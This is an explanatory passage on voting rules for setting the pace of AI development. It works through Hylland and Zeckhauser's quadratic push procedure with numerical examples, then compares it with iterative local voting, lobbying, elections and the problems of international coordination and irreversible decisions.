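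Hylland and Zeckhauser's procedure lets people choose the number itself. The organiser announces a tentative amount, and each person pays to push it up or down, with the price rising as the square of the push. The organiser adds up the pushes, announces a new amount, and repeats the process until the pushes cancel out. The last amount announced becomes the decision. In the original procedure people pay with points, but it is easiest to follow in dollars.

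Five hypothetical voters have ideal delays of 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 years. Each would pay $10 to avoid a delay one year from her ideal, $40 for two years and $90 for three, so her loss is $10 times the square of the distance in years.

| Delay | Total loss to the five voters |
|---|---|
| None | $1,170 |
| 1 year | $920 |
| 3 years | $720 |
| 4 years | $770 |
| 10 years | $3,170 |

Majority voting produces the median ideal, a delay of one year, while the efficient choice is the mean, three years. Let x be the delay and a be a voter's ideal delay. A little more delay is worth 20(a − x) dollars per year to her, which is negative if the delay is already longer than she wants. The total loss is smallest when the five voters' values add up to zero, which happens when x is the average of their ideals.

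Now suppose a push of b years costs 100b² dollars. Pushing further then costs 200b dollars per additional year, so a voter stops when 200b = 20(a − x), or b = (a − x)/10. Her push is proportional to what more delay is worth to her.

| Ideal delay | Push if the organiser announces 1 year | Push if the organiser announces 3 years | Payment at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | $9 |
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | $9 |
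| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | $4 |
| 4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | $1 |
| 10 | +0.9 | +0.7 | $49 |
| Total | +1.0 | 0 | $72 |

If the organiser starts with a delay of one year, the pushes raise it to two years in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 2.75 in the third, so it approaches three.

Averaging the delays that voters say they want would give the same result, but only if the voters are honest. The voter who wants ten years could get it by claiming to want 45. When she has to pay to push the result, pushing it by more than 0.7 years would cost her more than the extra delay is worth to her.

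The rounds settle only if the price is high enough. At $25 times b squared, the five voters would push the delay from one year to five, then back to one, and so on forever. Hylland and Zeckhauser deal with this by shrinking everyone's pushes when successive rounds move in different directions. In their computer tests with randomly generated preferences, the method took 37 rounds on average to reach a fairly accurate result, excluding cases where the answer was one person's favourite outcome.

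No country could hold 37 referendums to choose one number. Hylland and Zeckhauser expected small bodies such as university departments to try the method first. They also doubted that ordinary citizens, who each have so little influence, would work out their preferences carefully, whereas doing so is part of a legislator's job. But a vote among legislators would measure how strongly the legislators feel, which may differ from how strongly the people they represent feel.

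### When some voters have more at stake

If some voters care more than others, the efficient delay is a weighted average of their ideals. Let k be the number of dollars a voter would pay to avoid a delay one year from her ideal. Then the efficient delay is

x = (k₁a₁ + k₂a₂ + … + k₅a₅) / (k₁ + k₂ + … + k₅).

The five voters' pushes cancel at this delay because a voter with twice the k pushes twice as hard at the same distance from her ideal delay.

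| Who cares more | Efficient delay | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 years | 1 year |
| The voter who wants ten years, three times as much | 5 years | 1 year |
| Both voters who want no delay, three times as much | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| Both voters who want no delay, six times as much | 1 year | 1 year |

So if the two voters who want no delay care enough, majority voting gives the efficient answer.

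The efficient delay also depends on how voters' losses grow with distance from their ideals. If every year away from a voter's ideal cost her the same $50, the total loss would be $700 for a one-year delay and $800 for a three-year delay, and the one-year median would be efficient. The push rule would still work, because voters would push equally hard however far they were from their ideals, and the pushes would cancel at the median. A society therefore needs to know more than people's ideal delays to choose between the median and the mean.

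Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that each further step away from a person's ideal hurts her more than the last. That may not describe everyone's view of AI. Someone who thinks safety researchers need at least five years to solve a problem may see no value in extending a delay from 12 months to 13. She would spend nothing on that extra month, even if she would give a great deal for a five-year delay.

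The push rule also has less theory behind it than a yes-or-no vote does. Lalley and Weyl say their results have no direct implications for Hylland and Zeckhauser's model. Hylland and Zeckhauser found that people in small groups can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences. They expected this to be rare in large groups, because it takes detailed knowledge of what others want, but did not prove it.

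### Points and small steps

If the five voters had equal budgets of points and the ballot held no other question, they would all push with the same strength, and their pushes would cancel at one year. Hylland and Zeckhauser acknowledge that, for a single public good, their procedure is just a complicated form of weighted majority voting.

Points work better when people choose several numbers at once. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, three people choose two quantities, and each wants the result as close as possible to their ideal. The ideals are (1, 1), (1, 10) and (10, 1), so for each quantity the median ideal is 1 and the mean is 4. With equal points, both quantities settle at about 2.9. They stay below 4 because someone far from their ideal has no more points than someone close to it. Tideman and Plassmann point out that the costs and benefits in such an outcome balance in points but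 not necessarily in dollars.

*Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces* (Garg, Kamble and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that avoids repeated referendums by asking each voter only once. An organiser picks people at random, one at a time, and each may move the current proposal a short distance, which shrinks as the process goes on. The researchers tested three versions on the US federal budget with more than 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. One capped the sum of the squares of a person's changes, as Hylland and Zeckhauser's points do, another capped the sum of the changes, and the third capped the change to each budget item separately.

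Only the version with a separate cap for each item consistently settled on one budget. In theory, if people judge each item independently, that version leads to the median ideal for every item. The squared cap, which should have reflected intensity better, led to different budgets on different occasions. For a single number, such as years of delay, all three caps are the same rule. Each voter would move the delay by the permitted step towards her ideal, and it would drift to the median. As Garg and colleagues point out, steps of a fixed size show which direction a voter prefers but not how strongly she prefers it.

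### Who decides now

Citizens do not vote on the pace of AI today. The companies that build the most capable models decide when to train and release them, within legal limits. A company can pause its own work, reject an appeal from its employees or join a voluntary accord without asking the public. Governments can also negotiate with one another over AI without asking the public. The fight in Congress over state AI laws is about who may regulate developers and has not given citizens a direct say either.

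Some companies have let outsiders influence narrower decisions. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project gathered public views on how a model should behave, which Ovadya and colleagues consider a step from Level 0 towards Level 1. They place Meta's Oversight Board at Level 4 for its rulings on individual pieces of content, based on how far Meta has handed over those decisions, but at Level 1 for its broader policy recommendations. Neither the project nor the board has any authority over how fast Anthropic or Meta develops AI.

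Public bodies have begun to consult citizens too. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists several efforts, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and the Utah Common Ground Panels. Rose, who works at IBM and previously helped run public consultations at Meta, wants the public to set values and priorities and experts to decide how to put them into practice. This resembles a vote on values that leaves the probabilities to experts, but Rose does not propose weighting anyone's input by intensity.

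Nobody appears to have held an intensity-weighted vote on the pace of AI or published a detailed plan for one. The Inclusive.AI votes were about how AI systems should behave. *What happens after we stop AI*, an essay on LessWrong, calls for processes to govern the pace and direction of AI so that competitive pressure does not determine them. The author thinks everyone should have a say in AI's role in society, but would postpone most questions about that role until development has stopped.

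### What polls would have to measure

Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, though they agree much less on how to do it or whom to trust with it. Calling regulation urgent is a rough sign of intensity, but only among those who favor it, and opponents could still have more at stake in total. Support for regulation also differs from support for a slower pace, since someone could urgently want privacy rules without wanting to delay the next model.

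A study of willingness to pay would have to measure both sides' stakes in the same unit. For a private good, researchers can give people a reason to answer honestly. Tideman and Plassmann describe a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, in which the owner of an item names a price and then receives a random offer. She has to sell if the offer is above her price, and she keeps the item otherwise. She could miss a good sale by naming too high a price or be forced into a bad one by naming too low a price.

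Researchers cannot do this with a pause, because a pause applies to everyone or to no one. The method can also fail with private goods. Tideman and Plassmann cite work by Karni and Safra showing that people may not state their true value for something that resembles a lottery if they do not weigh outcomes simply by their probabilities. A delay in AI development resembles a lottery because its benefits depend on whether a disaster would otherwise have happened.

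Researchers could still learn more than a standard poll reveals by asking each person to choose between a delay and a tax rebate, and varying the size of the rebate between respondents. Asking about delays of several lengths would show how each person's losses grow as the delay gets further from the length she prefers. Separate questions about wealth and the probability of a catastrophe would help show whether people who value a delay at the same sum do so because they are rich, frightened or deeply concerned.

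The wording and layout of such questions need care. Garg and colleagues asked participants for their ideal budgets and how much they cared about each item, and found that the answers were prone to bias from the interface's design.

Extreme stakes would make even a well-designed survey imprecise. If one citizen in a hundred would pay $50,000 for a pause, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about ten such people, but it could easily contain seven or thirteen. The difference between seven and thirteen would move the estimated average stake by $300, when the average in the pause proposal is only $40. Researchers would have to survey about 62,000 people to bring the typical error from this source down to $20.

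### The intensity that politics already registers

Existing politics already takes some account of intensity. Hylland and Zeckhauser noticed that members of a university department often debate until they reach a consensus, even when they could take a vote. A long, passionate speech has more influence than a brief one, but not in proportion to its length, and someone who speaks passionately about everything loses influence. They thought this resembled their own square-root rule, except that debating uses up people's time, while spending points uses up no real resources.

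Lobbying reflects intensity much less evenly. Suppose each dollar spent on lobbying over the pause raises that side's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. A dollar of lobbying would then be worth 10 cents to each of the sixty and 25 cents to each of the forty, so none of them would spend anything. Only someone with more than $1,000 at stake would. A company with $1 million at stake would gain $1,000 in expected value from its first dollar. It would lobby even if it were opposed by 100,000 citizens with $100 each at stake, who would not lobby although together they have ten times as much to lose.

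Under quadratic voting, by contrast, the first small fraction of a vote costs almost nothing, so people with small stakes also buy some. In ordinary politics, campaign groups can partly close this gap by collecting donations from many people, but each supporter is tempted to let others pay.

Elections may do better than lobbying, even though each person has one vote. In 1987 the economists Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull analysed how candidates compete for voters who also care about things other than policy, such as party or personality. Suppose that, on the pause proposal, Ms. Abbott backs the forty and Mr. Barnes backs the sixty. Apart from the pause, the voters in each group are spread evenly from a $500 preference for Abbott to a $500 preference for Barnes.

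Voters who agree with Abbott about the pause vote for her unless they prefer Barnes by more than their stake. Abbott therefore expects votes from 30 of the forty (75 percent) and 24 of the sixty (40 percent). She wins by 54 votes to 46, even though most voters prefer Barnes's position on the pause. If Barnes wants to win, he should adopt her position too, so the side with the larger total willingness to pay gets its way without a new voting rule.

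But candidates pay attention to stakes only if those stakes can change votes. If the forty were more partisan, with preferences ranging up to $2,000 in either direction, they would care about the pause as much as before, but fewer of them would be swing voters. Only about 56 percent of them would vote for Abbott, and she would lose by 46.5 votes to 53.5 on average.

The result also depends on voters knowing where the candidates stand and on the winner keeping her promise, but it still complicates the case for quadratic voting. A majority-rule referendum may do worse than an ordinary election at maximizing total willingness to pay, and turnout may also make the vote count partly reflect how strongly people feel. A fair test of a new rule would compare it with politics as people practise it, including lobbying.

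### People and countries outside the vote

A national vote leaves out foreigners, although AI developed in one country can help or harm people everywhere. If 300 people abroad each had $20 at stake on the same side as the sixty, that side's total would rise from $6,000 to $12,000, more than the other side's $10,000. The forty would still win a quadratic vote, because it counts only the stakes of people who can buy votes.

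A worldwide electorate would include those people, but if votes cost dollars, wealth gaps between countries would affect the outcome much more than wealth gaps within one country. The organisers would also need reliable voter rolls everywhere and the cooperation of governments that do not hold free elections.

Future people cannot vote under any rule. A trustee could vote for them, but the squared price makes that expensive. If each extra vote adds 2 percentage points to a side's chance, 1,000 people with $10 each at stake would each buy a tenth of a vote, for a total of 100 votes costing $10. A trustee would pay $10,000 for the same number. The organiser could give the trustee 100 free votes, but would first have to decide how many future people to count and what they would want, even though some of them might exist only if the vote went a particular way.

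A country's vote also doesn't bind its rivals. Suppose two identical countries each have 40 worried citizens and 60 eager ones. If both countries pause, each worried citizen gains $400 worth of safety at a cost of $150, for a net gain of $250. If only one country pauses, its worried citizens get half the safety benefit at the same cost, so each has a net gain of only $50. Each eager citizen loses $100 from a pause in either case.

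| Question on the ballot | Total for the worried | Total for the eager | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should our country pause alone? | $2,000 | $6,000 | No pause |
| Should both countries pause? | $10,000 | $6,000 | Pause |

Both countries would reject pausing alone but approve a joint pause. Each country could vote on a pause that takes effect only if the other pauses too, but the two governments would still have to agree on terms and check that neither was cheating.

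Irreversible decisions raise a different problem. Voters can allow for permanence when they judge their stakes, but if a society votes repeatedly on an irreversible step, one mistaken approval may be enough for the step to be taken. Suppose somebody proposes every year to release a dangerous model that anyone can copy, and voters correctly reject the proposal 95 percent of the time. If each year's error is independent, the chance that they approve it at least once in ten years is about 40 percent. The same would apply to yearly proposals for a ban that permanently disperses the researchers working on a treatment.

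The organiser could require two separate votes in favour of an irreversible step. If the errors in those votes were also independent, the chance of a wrong approval in ten years would fall to about 2.5 percent. But voters misled by the same false report would probably make the same mistake both times, and the extra vote would delay or block some irreversible steps worth taking.
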